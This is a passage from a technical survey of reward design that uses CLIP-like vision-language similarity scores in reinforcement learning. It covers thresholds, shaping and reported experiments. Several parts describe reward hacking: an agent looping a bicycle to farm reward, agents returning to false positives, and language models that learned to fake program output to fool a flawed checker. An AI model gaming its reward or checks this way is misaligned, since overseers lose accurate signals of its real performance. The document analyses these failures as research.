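Suppose kneeling moves the image embedding 0.3 from its start against the old background and 0.6 against a new one. The dot product is 0.030 in both cases, but the cosine falls from 0.22 to 0.11 with the new background. The cosine is also undefined in the first frame, where the displacement is zero, and it can magnify noise in the next few frames.

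The squared straight-line distance has a different weakness:

‖(s − s₀) − (g − b)‖² = ‖s − s₀‖² + ‖g − b‖² − 2(s − s₀)·(g − b)

With the same numbers, the first frame has a squared distance of 0.20, and kneeling against the old background has a squared distance of 0.23. A smaller distance is supposed to mean a better match, so standing still would score better than kneeling.

In the robot kitchen, the cosine worked best for goals given as pictures and the straight-line distance for goals given in words. Cui and colleagues judged this by how closely the distribution of scores over all the recorded frames matched the set of frames that actually showed the goal. But when they mixed recordings of different kitchen tasks, none of the 25 top-ranked frames was correct for any of the six goals given in words. CLIP got 77.3% right with goal pictures from the same kitchen and 37.0% with pictures from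 the internet.

If all image embeddings differ from the text embeddings by the same vector, that vector cancels in s − s₀, so a constant modality gap cannot explain why words did so much worse than pictures. More likely, the change from "closed" to "open" points in a different direction in the text embeddings than in the image embeddings.

The cosine was useful for training when the goals were pictures. Cui and colleagues used it to reward an agent that learned only from recorded attempts, with selected internet pictures as the goal. The agent reached 90.8% of the expert's return, compared with 80.7% for one that imitated the recordings. They warn that the score is sensitive to the robot's arm blocking the view and that it works better for tasks that visibly change an object than for tasks that depend on location.

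### The dot-product version in training

Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the dot-product form with CLIP in a side experiment in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*. Their baseline prompt was the opposite action, such as "close microwave" for the goal "open microwave", rather than a neutral description. Their main method, LAMP, takes its reward from R3M, a model trained on first-person videos to judge whether a sentence describes the change from one image to a later one.

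Adeniji and colleagues first plotted the scores over an expert's successful episode. The scores from R3M, the CLIP version and a third model were noisy and did not rise smoothly as the robot made progress. They concluded that an agent was unlikely to learn a task reliably from such a reward alone. They used it only for pretraining, where it had a weight of 0.1 and a bonus for exploring new situations had a weight of 0.9. The agent then trained on a hand-written reward for the actual task.

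Pretraining with the CLIP displacement reward worked reasonably well on picking up a cup, the only task used to compare models, though R3M gave more consistent results. It is hard to tell how much the meaning of the prompts contributed. In a separate test with R3M and no exploration bonus, agents pretrained on snippets of Shakespeare later learned the task about as well as agents pretrained on relevant instructions. The Shakespeare agents fell clearly behind only when the bonus was added. A noisy reward can apparently be useful for pretraining even when its text is unrelated to the task.

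### A side-by-side test

Lundgren's master's thesis, *Shaping Rewards with Temporal Information to Guide Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compared displacement and regularization on six Meta-World tasks for a robot arm. The set-up differs a good deal from an unmodified CLIP. The encoders come from LIV, a model trained to track progress on tasks. Small networks on top of the encoders are trained while the agent learns, as in FuRL, the method of Fu and colleagues. The agent also received a reward for success, and its memory started with 50 successful episodes.

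The table gives the average success rate in percent over 150 training episodes, measured at a cutoff that depends on the task. Each task had four runs. The displacement reward uses the cosine, and the regularized reward uses α = 0.4. Lundgren tried applying each transformation before and after the added networks, and the table shows the results for after.

| Similarity reward | Baseline "robot arm beside table" | Task-specific baseline, such as "closed door" |
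|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| Plain FuRL similarity | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| Displacement | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| Goal-baseline regularization | 49.0 | 41.9 |

Both transformations beat plain similarity when they used the general baseline, but most or all of the gain disappeared when they used the task-specific one. This is surprising, because "closed door" should isolate the change to an open door better than a description of the room does. Perhaps the encoder barely distinguishes the two door prompts, so the direction between them is mostly noise. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since there were only four runs per task.

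The weight of the similarity reward, ρ, mattered more than either transformation. The results in the table use ρ = 0.05. Raising ρ to 1 improved the result for the plain similarity reward from 44.5% to 63.8%, well above the best result in the table. Lundgren did not repeat this for the displacement and regularized rewards, so it is unclear whether they would still have an advantage at a better weight.

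The thesis also tested how quickly agents found their first success without the 50 examples, when the similarity score was the only nonzero reward. The first success took an average of 317 episodes with regularization, 349 with the plain similarity and 444 with displacement. Runs of the same task often differed by hundreds of episodes, so these averages do not reliably rank the three methods.

A fixed pair of sentences may also be too simple for a task with several stages. For example, the direction from "a robot arm" to "a robot arm holding a cup" gives little guidance on how to reach the cup. Zhou and colleagues argue that goal-baseline regularization is not adaptable enough for complex tasks. Their method uses a new direction for each stage and projects the images as well as the text.

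## Thresholding the score into success or failure

A binary reward turns the score into a yes-or-no judgment:

r = 1 if score > β, otherwise 0

The score can be the raw similarity, the softmax share or any other transformed value. Thresholding it at β removes all differences between scores on the same side of β. A robot that has almost knelt therefore gets the same reward as one that stands still, and a kneel that barely passes gets the same reward as a perfect one.

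Thresholding stops the agent from collecting small rewards for failing. Suppose the task is to kneel, and kneeling ends the episode. With the two-prompt softmax at τ = 0.01, kneeling immediately earns 0.88, while standing for 100 steps at 0.27 per step earns 27 without discounting. With a threshold of 0.8 on the softmax share, kneeling earns 1 and standing earns nothing.

### Two thresholds on the five frames

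The table shows the results of applying one threshold to the raw score and another to the softmax share at τ = 0.01. It again includes the empty room as a sixth frame.

| Frame | What it shows | Raw score | Above 0.242? | Softmax share | Above 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | 0.220 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | Standing, after a camera shift | 0.245 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3 | Crouching | 0.240 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
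| 4 | Kneeling, against a changed background | 0.235 | 0 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 5 | Kneeling | 0.250 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 6 | Empty room | 0.120 | 0 | 0.88 | 1 |

The threshold on the raw score counts standing in frame 2 as a success and kneeling in frame 4 as a failure. No other threshold on the raw score classifies all five frames correctly, because frame 2 scores higher than frame 4. With the softmax share, any threshold between 0.62 and 0.88 classifies all five correctly.

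With only two prompts, the temperature and the threshold on the share together set a single cutoff on the prompt contrast. For example, a share above 0.8 at τ = 0.01 and a share above 0.535 at τ = 0.1 both mean a contrast above 0.0139. Thresholding also removes the problem of saturation, and small remaining camera effects no longer matter unless they push a frame across the threshold. However, the empty room still gets the same reward as kneeling.

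### One reward for many goals

Baumli and colleagues used a thresholded softmax to train agents that follow many different instructions. At each step, the program computes the current goal's softmax probability against a fixed sample of the environment's other tasks. If the probability exceeds the threshold β, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode continues, up to a time limit.

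Ending the episode at the first reward removes the incentive to idle. The return is γᵗ⁻¹ if the reward comes at step t, so the agent does best by succeeding early. However, a false positive also gives the full reward and ends the episode. With γ = 0.95, a false positive three steps away yields a return of 0.90 and a true success ten steps away only 0.63, so an agent following the best policy goes to the false positive.

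Even rare errors add up over an episode. If each of the 100 frames in a failed episode had an independent 1% chance of passing the threshold by mistake, about 63% of failed episodes would end in an undeserved reward. Neighboring frames look alike, so their errors are not independent and the real share would be lower.

Baumli and colleagues tested the reward in two environments. In Playhouse, a simulated home that the agent sees in first person, the tasks were to find an object, lift it, or put it near another object. In AndroidEnv, an emulated phone, the agent had to open an app, either from a set of ten common apps or from a larger set that added fifty lesser-known ones. In both environments, the true reward rose along with the CLIP reward during training.

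Baumli and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the two rewards to errors in the CLIP reward. Some of the gap may also come from a failure to generalize, because the CLIP return comes from training and the true return from held-out goals, according to the caption of their plot. They saw no reward hacking, in which the true reward falls while the measured one keeps rising, but they limit this finding to their training budget. The tasks may also have made hacking harder, since a phone showing the wrong app probably matches one of the negative prompts well.

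"Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" outperformed "Open [TASK]" in these experiments, so prompt wording mattered even with the softmax. If all prompts in the softmax share a template, the softmax cancels any effect of the template that changes every score by the same amount. The better template therefore probably helped CLIP tell the apps apart.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold can be judged by its precision, the share of rewarded frames that actually show success, and its recall, the share of successes that get a reward. A higher β usually raises precision and lowers recall. Baumli and colleagues varied β on a fixed set of Playhouse recordings, using CLIP models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models had a better trade-off between precision and recall, and agents trained with them earned higher true returns.

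Rocamonde and colleagues found a similar trend in the raw scores for kneeling: the scores of goal frames and other frames overlapped less with larger encoders. When scores overlap a lot, any threshold will accept many mismatches or reject many matches. The scores of Neece and colleagues' construction pictures illustrate this. If the scores of matches and mismatches both follow bell-shaped distributions, a threshold of 0.192 accepts 90% of the matches but also 37% of the mismatches. Raising the threshold to 0.271 reduces the accepted mismatches to 1%, but only 24% of the matches are still accepted.

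Precision also depends on how common success is. Suppose a threshold accepts 97% of frames that show success and 1% of those that don't. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its precision is 99%. Early in training, when perhaps one frame in a thousand shows success, its precision is 9%. A precision-recall curve computed from recordings with many successes therefore overstates how precise the reward will be early in training.

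Di Palo, Byravan and colleagues put a threshold on CLIP scores in *Towards A Unified Agent with Foundation Models* (2023), a few months before Baumli and colleagues did. Their simulated robot arm stacked colored objects. Unmodified CLIP scored correct and incorrect descriptions of a scene almost the same, so they fine-tuned it on about 1,000 labeled images from the simulator. A similarity threshold of 0.8 then worked best. This threshold does not carry over to other models, since it is far above the scores unmodified CLIP gives real pictures.

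Di Palo and colleagues prioritized precision over recall. They argue that a missed success only means that training takes more episodes, while an undeserved reward can disrupt learning. This is especially plausible for their method, because the agent imitates stored episodes that earned a reward, including any that earned it by mistake. *VLAW* (2026) also favors precision, using a generative model as the judge and accepting a run only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8.

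### Why false positives may hurt more

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, made the most detailed case for this preference. Their agents played three games using a written walkthrough, one instruction at a time. Two existing reward models, Pixl2R and ELLM-, compared the agent's behavior with the current instruction. Pixl2R used only the latest frame, while ELLM- used several. Both used CLIP models that the researchers had fine-tuned on expert play.

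Both methods originally gave the similarity as a reward at every step until the total for an instruction reached 2.0, and then moved on to the next instruction. At a similarity of 0.25, an agent would reach that total in eight steps whatever it did. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, agents got rewards in large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs. The similarity also stayed high when Huang and colleagues reversed the order of the frames or added "do not" to the instruction.

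Their theoretical argument treats the reward as an estimate h(s) of the return still available from state s. The true value under the best policy is V\*(s). A false positive makes h(s) too high, and a false negative makes it too low. A result from earlier work then limits the loss that wrong estimates can cause:

loss ≤ (1 − λ)γ · ( E\*[Σₜ (λγ)ᵗ⁻¹ (V\*(sₜ) − h(sₜ))] + E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (h(sₜ) − Ṽ(sₜ))] )

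E\* averages over runs of the best policy, and E averages over runs of the agent's own policy. Ṽ is the best achievable value in the task as modified by h, and λ sets how much the agent relies on real rewards instead of h. Underestimates increase the E\* term, which counts only states that the best policy visits, while overestimates increase the E term, which counts whatever states the agent visits. Since the agent goes where the estimates are high, overestimates can reinforce themselves.

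The argument suggests that false positives do more harm than false negatives, but it doesn't prove that they always do. It compares upper limits on the loss, not the losses themselves. It also requires that h never exceed what the agent can get by taking the best action and then collecting the next state's estimate. A false negative can violate this condition too. If a state has the correct estimate but the next state on the best route wrongly gets 0, the first state's estimate is too high by comparison.

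Huang and colleagues also ran experiments in the first rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, using artificial rewards computed from the agent's position. The agents described here also got an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. With the bonus alone, they always learned to leave through the right door. Adding correct rewards for each instruction kept success at 100% and made learning somewhat faster. When the agents also got small rewards for merely coming near a target, success fell to 73%. When they could earn rewards for instructions out of order, success fell to 17% because they kept heading for the exit without the key.

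Huang and colleagues treat the run with only the bonus as one in which every instruction reward is a false negative, and conclude that false positives are worse. This conclusion depends on the bonus, because missing rewards are harmless only if something else leads the agent to the goal. Agents with neither the bonus nor instruction rewards never succeeded, while those with only correct instruction rewards reached 100% success.

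In another test, Huang and colleagues either removed the rewards for x% of the subgoals or added small one-time rewards in x% of the map. The added rewards did more damage, but there were also more of them, because x% of the map contains many more places than x% of the subgoals. That imbalance may still be realistic, since most tasks have far more ways to fail than to succeed.

### Random errors and learnable errors

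Research on language models offers more evidence, because developers often train them with binary rewards for correct answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed what happens when the checker makes random errors. A correct answer earns a reward with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and a wrong one with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR). The average advantage of being correct is therefore

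J = TPR − FPR

As long as J is positive, training still moves toward correct answers, but more slowly. Raising the false positive rate by 10 percentage points lowers J by the same amount as raising the false negative rate by 10 percentage points.

Experiments with random errors show at most a modest difference between the effects of false positives and false negatives. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learning to program reached a peak reward of 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. These are single runs, and the paper cautions that they don't establish a general preference for precision or recall.

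Errors that follow a pattern affect training differently from random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using a checker with deliberate flaws. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as good as with a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", progress stopped early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models learned to write fake program output, and their accuracy fell to almost zero.

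*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that an error's frequency matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger it. An agent can probably learn to trigger CLIP's errors, because a frozen encoder with a fixed threshold gives the same picture the same reward every time. If the agent finds a false positive, it can return to it. Likewise, if kneeling scores below the threshold against one background, the agent can learn to kneel in front of another.

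### BiMI: a single payment that shrinks with frequency

To reduce false positives, Huang and colleagues proposed BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information. Its reward for instruction l is

r = max(1[score ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0)

1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and q̂ is the threshold. The agent gets the reward only once, and then the program moves on to the next instruction. The agent can therefore no longer accumulate reward from a run of mediocre scores.

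The number p(l) is the share of steps at which the score passed the threshold in the previous round of training. An instruction whose score passes 1% of the time gives a reward of 0.99, while one whose score passes 60% of the time gives 0.40. The idea of rewarding rarer passes more comes from mutual information, which here measures how much the agent's behavior reveals about the instruction. A pass reveals little about the instruction if the score passes no matter what the agent does.

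This reduces the reward for a false positive as the agent exploits it more often, but it reduces the reward for a true success in the same way. If the goal is to stay kneeling and the agent manages this 90% of the time, the reward falls to 0.10.

The table gives results for Montezuma's Revenge, Minigrid (where the agent must touch objects in a set order), and Crafter (a two-dimensional survival game). "Binary" means the method uses the threshold and single reward without p(l). The score combines the success rates on individual instructions, giving more weight to those that agents rarely complete.

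| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, binary | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R and bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, binary | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
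| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- and bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In all three games, agents trained with the original similarity rewards did worse than agents given no added reward. Thresholding helped most in Minigrid, where it more than doubled the Pixl2R score. In Montezuma's Revenge it made almost no difference by itself.

In Crafter, BiMI lowered scores with both reward models. Huang and colleagues explain that players must repeat actions such as drinking water to survive, and p(l) reduces the reward for anything frequent. But every agent with instruction rewards did worse than an agent without them. The fixed walkthrough did not account for events such as a zombie attack, so even a perfect reward for following it might not have helped much.

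The fairest test of BiMI is to compare the exploration bonus with and without it. In Montezuma's Revenge, adding BiMI raised the score by more than half. In Minigrid, the difference was within the variation between runs, and in Crafter the combination did much worse than the bonus alone.

### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

Huang and colleagues set q̂ with a method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that gives error guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. The method requires a calibration set of true matches. Suppose the set has 99 matches and q̂ is their tenth-lowest score. If a new match comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls below q̂ with 10% probability. The threshold therefore accepts at least 90% of new matches on average.

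(The algorithm printed in the paper takes the 90th percentile of the matching scores rather than the 10th. That would reject about 90% of true matches, while the reported recall is above 94%, so this is probably a slip in the description.)

The guarantee limits missed successes, which Huang and colleagues consider less harmful than false positives. It does not limit false positives, because the calibration set contains no failures. In one of their tests in Crafter, using the video encoder X-CLIP, the calibrated threshold accepted 97% of the matching pairs, but only 21% of the pairs it accepted were real matches.

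Huang and colleagues write that the threshold also minimizes false positives, citing *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016). The theorem in that paper applies to a threshold on the true probability that an example belongs to a class, which a CLIP similarity is not. Even with the true probability, the smallest achievable number of false positives could be large.

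A designer could calibrate on failures instead, and choose a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. This would limit false positives, but only among failures like those in the calibration set, and training changes which failures occur. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that earlier guarantees exclude many cases in which a system's own actions change the data it receives. The paper extends the theory to any distribution, but the general version requires far too much computation to be practical.

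*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes policy training as a case of this problem. The usual correction weights each calibration example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but these ratios are hard to estimate in high-dimensional spaces. The paper avoids estimating them by setting an adjustable upper limit on the ratio. BiMI has no such correction, so its guarantee does not extend to states the agent seeks out later.

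Huang and colleagues report that agents can fail even when the reward model's precision on test data is 0.98, and they attribute this to unfamiliar states. But the same row of their table lists a recall of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.947, and these three figures cannot all be correct. The accuracy, recall and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fit a precision of about 0.76. If the precision was 0.76, about a quarter of the rewards were already wrong on the test data, and unfamiliar states may not explain the whole failure.

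Another safeguard is to withhold the reward in unfamiliar states. In *Subgoals as Compass*, Choi, Jeong and Han (2026) set the reward to zero if an image is not similar enough to any of a few labeled examples. The empty room would probably get no reward under this rule. Their agents learned to fetch a key and open a door in a simple grid world, succeeding almost every time. But on a humanoid, irrelevant poses that looked like the examples passed the filter, and training failed.

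### Sparse feedback and exploration bonuses

With a binary reward, the agent gets no feedback before its first success, which can take a long time. Di Palo and colleagues found that random actions stacked one object on another about once in 1,000 steps and stacked all three objects less than once in a million steps, although the best solutions take only two and four steps, respectively.

A strict threshold lengthens the wait for the first reward. If success happens by chance in one episode out of 1,000 and the threshold detects 24% of successes, the first reward comes after about 4,000 episodes on average. Even if false negatives only delay learning, the delay can be longer than the training budget allows.

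Di Palo and colleagues had a language model split each task into subgoals, such as "The robot is grasping the red object", and tested each with the CLIP threshold so that the agent could earn rewards sooner. Their agent learned to stack three objects, while an agent rewarded only for completing the whole task had not yet earned any reward. But each subgoal needs its own test, and each test can produce false positives.

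Huang and colleagues' results suggest that an exploration bonus, which needs no subgoals, works well with sparse, fairly reliable rewards but cannot make up for unreliable ones. In Minigrid, the bonus alone scored 55.5. Adding the original Pixl2R reward lowered the score to 17.3, while adding the BiMI version instead gave 57.7.

In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generate a video of the robot completing the task and reward the agent at each step for resembling it. If any frame has a similarity of at least 0.95 to the end of the video, a large vision-language model judges whether the best-matching frame shows success. If it does, every step of the episode receives an additional reward.

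In their tests on simulated robot-arm tasks, successes were too rare for efficient learning without the bonus. Using the bonus alone could give high rewards to runs in which the arm moved correctly but did not complete the task. A weight of 1 on the success signal led to poor results in opening a faucet, and a weight of 50 made training unstable in sliding a plate, but a weight of 10 worked for both.

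## Rewarding the change between frames

Unlike a binary reward, a reward for the change in score from one frame to the next gives the agent feedback at every step:

r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states (not embeddings) before and after the action. The potential Φ is the score of a state's image, which can be the raw score, the softmax share or any other number that depends only on the state. The reward is positive when the score rises, negative when it falls, and zero when the agent stands still. MineCLIP's "delta" form is a reward of this kind, whereas the displacement rewards compare each frame with the first frame of the episode.

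### The shaping theorem

An agent can exploit a reward for progress if it isn't penalized for losing progress. In a 1990s experiment, an agent on a simulated bicycle got extra reward for moving toward a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward again each time around.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of extra reward that avoids this:

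F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F to the task reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever function Φ is. The method is known as potential-based shaping. To see why it works, add up F over an episode of T steps:

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and last appears twice in this telescoping sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

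The potential Φ must be zero at the end of an episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this also applies when a time limit cuts the episode off. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards the agent for being in a high-scoring state when time runs out.

At γ = 1, the extra reward around a loop that returns to its starting state adds up to Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, unlike the bicycle's reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use this as the intuition for the whole theorem, since an extra reward is safe in the undiscounted case if it adds up to zero around every cycle.

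*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also states a converse to the theorem, that without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the proof needs a technical assumption about the environment's transitions. They also mention that Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time, which matters when the potential is learned during training.

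Potential-based shaping can speed up or slow down learning, even though it keeps the optimal policy the same. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that starts with Φ added to its value estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which saves time if it is accurate but has to be unlearned if it is not.

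### Offsets and discounting

Raw CLIP scores come with a large offset: they lie around 0.235 in the five-frame episode and vary by only 0.03. Adding a constant c to every potential changes F by

γc − c = −(1 − γ)c

At γ = 1 this is zero, so the offset cancels. With γ = 0.95, an agent that stands still at a score of 0.235 gets −0.012 per step, and small improvements become negative too. As Müller and Kudenko show, F is negative whenever the potential rises by less than

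((1 − γ)/γ)·Φ(s)

which is also about 0.012 here. A robot that takes ten steps to go from standing at 0.220 to kneeling at 0.250 gains only 0.003 per step. Its shaping reward is therefore between −0.008 and −0.010 at every step, although it makes steady progress.

If the final potential is zero, this doesn't change which policy is best, but it can slow down learning. If an agent's value estimates start at zero, every action it tries, including the right one, looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a grid world where the potential was a perfect guide to the goal. They shifted the potential by various constants, and for each initial value estimate only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

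For raw CLIP scores, subtracting 0.22 from Φ would solve most of the problem. The potential would run from 0 to 0.03, and each of the ten steps toward kneeling would earn a positive reward. But the final potential has to stay at zero, so a large shift makes the potential jump at the end of the episode. In one version of the grid world, the agent lost 1 point per step, and the matching shift (with initial estimates of zero) was −20. The agent then received a shaping reward of about +20 on the last step of every episode, even when it had run out of time. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had ended and never learned to reach the goal.

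### The score as the only reward

The theorem is about adding F to an existing task reward. If there is no task reward, it only guarantees that the optimal policies are those for a reward of zero, and for a reward of zero every policy is optimal. What the agent learns then depends on details that would be harmless otherwise:

| Reward | Return over T steps | What the agent gains from |
|---|---|---|
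| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), final potential set to 0 | −Φ(s₀) | Nothing |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), final potential kept | γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) | A high score in the last frame |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | (1 − γ)·Σₜ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁) + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) | High scores throughout, as with the raw score |

In the second row, for a given episode length, the return depends only on the first and last frames. An agent could lie on the floor for 99 steps and kneel in the last one. But it would have little reason to kneel even then, because at γ = 0.95, only 0.6% of the last frame's score counts toward the return in a 100-frame episode. Kneeling instead of standing at the end would raise the return by 0.0002.

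If the agent can end the episode, discounting creates a worse problem. Suppose the robot can end it by kneeling after ten steps, with a final score of 0.25, or by falling over after one step, with a final score of 0.22. The returns are 0.95¹⁰·0.25 − 0.22 = −0.070 for kneeling and 0.95·0.22 − 0.22 = −0.011 for falling over, so falling over has the higher return. Without the γ inside the reward, kneeling has a positive return and falling over has a return of zero.

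The formula in the third row follows from a step in Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, who split the plain difference into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = (1 − γ)Φ(s′) + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

The first part is the score on a smaller scale, and the second is shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. In long episodes, an agent trained on plain differences therefore has nearly the same best policy as one trained on the score. If some other pose scores higher than kneeling, training on differences doesn't correct that.

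Cancellation can be unwelcome even when there is a task reward, because two runs with the same start and outcome get the same total whatever happened in between. For this reason, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) chose to give up the theorem's guarantee in *World Potential Model*. They trained language models on household and science tasks in text-based worlds, using a potential based on how many milestones the agent has passed. When adding up the rewards, they used a discount factor γ′ smaller than the γ inside F, so the potential k steps ahead keeps a weight of (γ − γ′)γ′ᵏ⁻¹ instead of canceling.

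The success rate rose in all six combinations of model and environment, by an average of 5.1 percentage points over training on the outcome alone. The comparison doesn't include ordinary shaping with γ′ = γ, so it can't show whether giving up the guarantee helped.

### Noise in the differences

Taking differences magnifies random errors. If each frame's score has an independent error with variance σ², the difference between two frames has variance

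Var(ε′ − ε) = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

Meanwhile the signal shrinks, because each step contains only part of the progress. For the robot that gains 0.003 per step, if each score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.005, the difference between two scores has an error with a standard deviation of 0.0071. This is more than twice the signal, so about one step in three gets a reward with the wrong sign. Between the first and last frames, the signal is 0.030 and the standard deviation of the error is still 0.0071.

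These errors also telescope, so they don't build up over an episode. At γ = 1, the total is off only by the error in the last frame minus the error in the first. But the individual rewards still matter, because a learning algorithm uses them to determine which actions were useful.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the errors in neighboring frames have correlation c, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − c), which is only 0.2σ² at c = 0.9. Taking differences therefore suppresses anything that changes slowly, such as daylight, and removes a fixed camera offset completely at γ = 1, but it magnifies whatever flickers from frame to frame.

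Ma and colleagues measured how often similarity to a picture of the finished task fell during successful demonstrations by a real robot arm. With CLIP, it fell in 43.8% of steps, close to the 50% expected by chance. Sentences probably work no better than pictures as goals, since they did much worse in Cui and colleagues' kitchen tests.

Measuring the change over several steps instead of one would increase the signal without increasing the noise. If progress is steady, the difference across ten steps is ten times as large, while its error still comes from only two frames. However, the agent then has to work out which of the ten actions caused the change.

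### The five frames as differences

The table shows the reward for each step of the five-frame episode, using the raw score and the two-prompt softmax share at τ = 0.01 as potentials.

| Step | What happens | Raw score, γ = 1 | Raw score, γ = 0.95 | Softmax share, γ = 1 | Softmax share, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The camera shifts, the robot keeps standing | +0.025 | +0.013 | 0 | −0.01 |
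| 2 to 3 | The robot crouches | −0.005 | −0.017 | +0.35 | +0.32 |
| 3 to 4 | The robot kneels, the background changes | −0.005 | −0.017 | +0.26 | +0.21 |
| 4 to 5 | The background changes back, the robot keeps kneeling | +0.015 | +0.003 | 0 | −0.04 |

With the raw score, the agent gets the most reward for the camera shift and the rest for the background change, and it loses reward for both of the robot's useful movements. Rewarding differences does limit the damage from the camera shift, because the agent gets the 0.025 only once and would lose it if the camera moved back. If the reward were the raw score itself, the agent would get the extra 0.025 at every step it spent in front of the shifted camera.

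With the softmax share, all the reward comes from the useful movements when γ = 1. Discounting adds a small penalty for staying still, which is larger for kneeling (−0.04) than for standing (−0.01) because kneeling has the higher potential. The frame without the robot is still a problem. Its softmax share is 0.88, so a standing robot that walks out of the picture gains 0.61, as much as it would for kneeling down.

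### Potentials from video: VIP and LIV

Rewarding the change in score between frames works better if the score rises steadily as the agent approaches the goal. CLIP isn't trained to produce such a score, because it learns from individual captioned pictures rather than sequences. Ma and colleagues trained an image encoder called VIP on videos of people doing everyday tasks. The training loss treats the distance between a frame and the final frame of a clip as an estimate of how many steps remain. The potential is the negative distance from the current frame to a picture of the goal. On the robot demonstrations, this potential fell in 24.3% of steps, compared with 43.8% for CLIP.

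Ma and colleagues first used this reward for planning in a simulated kitchen. A program proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions, tried them in the simulator and picked those with the highest total reward. As they note, that total amounts to the score of the last frame, so rewarding the change between frames had no effect here. VIP solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when the program could try more sequences. The two strongest alternative encoders often did worse with more sequences, apparently because the more thorough search found images that scored well without being closer to the goal.

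The individual differences did matter in a second test, on a real robot. The robot learned by imitating about 20 demonstrations per task, giving more weight to steps with a high reward. It folded a towel in 90% of trials, compared with 20% when all steps had equal weight.

*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to goals expressed in words. The model starts from CLIP's weights and trains further on captioned kitchen videos, using a loss that combines VIP's with CLIP's. Lundgren later used its encoders. The table gives success rates in percent for planning with sentences as goals in two simulated environments. "Fine-tuned" means additional training on recordings from the same environment.

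| Encoder | Franka Kitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 18.2 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2 | 30.7 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| LIV | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| LIV, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Unmodified CLIP solved none of the kitchen tasks, and LIV was hardly better until it was fine-tuned on recordings from that kitchen. Fine-tuning LIV on the same recordings with CLIP's loss helped less than using LIV's loss. It brought the last frame of each recording close to its sentence but left the scores of earlier frames uneven, as one would expect from a loss that uses only the last frame.

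### Reward-Zero

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, returned to an unmodified CLIP in March 2026. Their potential adds a penalty for resembling the first frame of the episode:

Φ(s) = 0.7·(s·g) − 0.3·(s·s₀)

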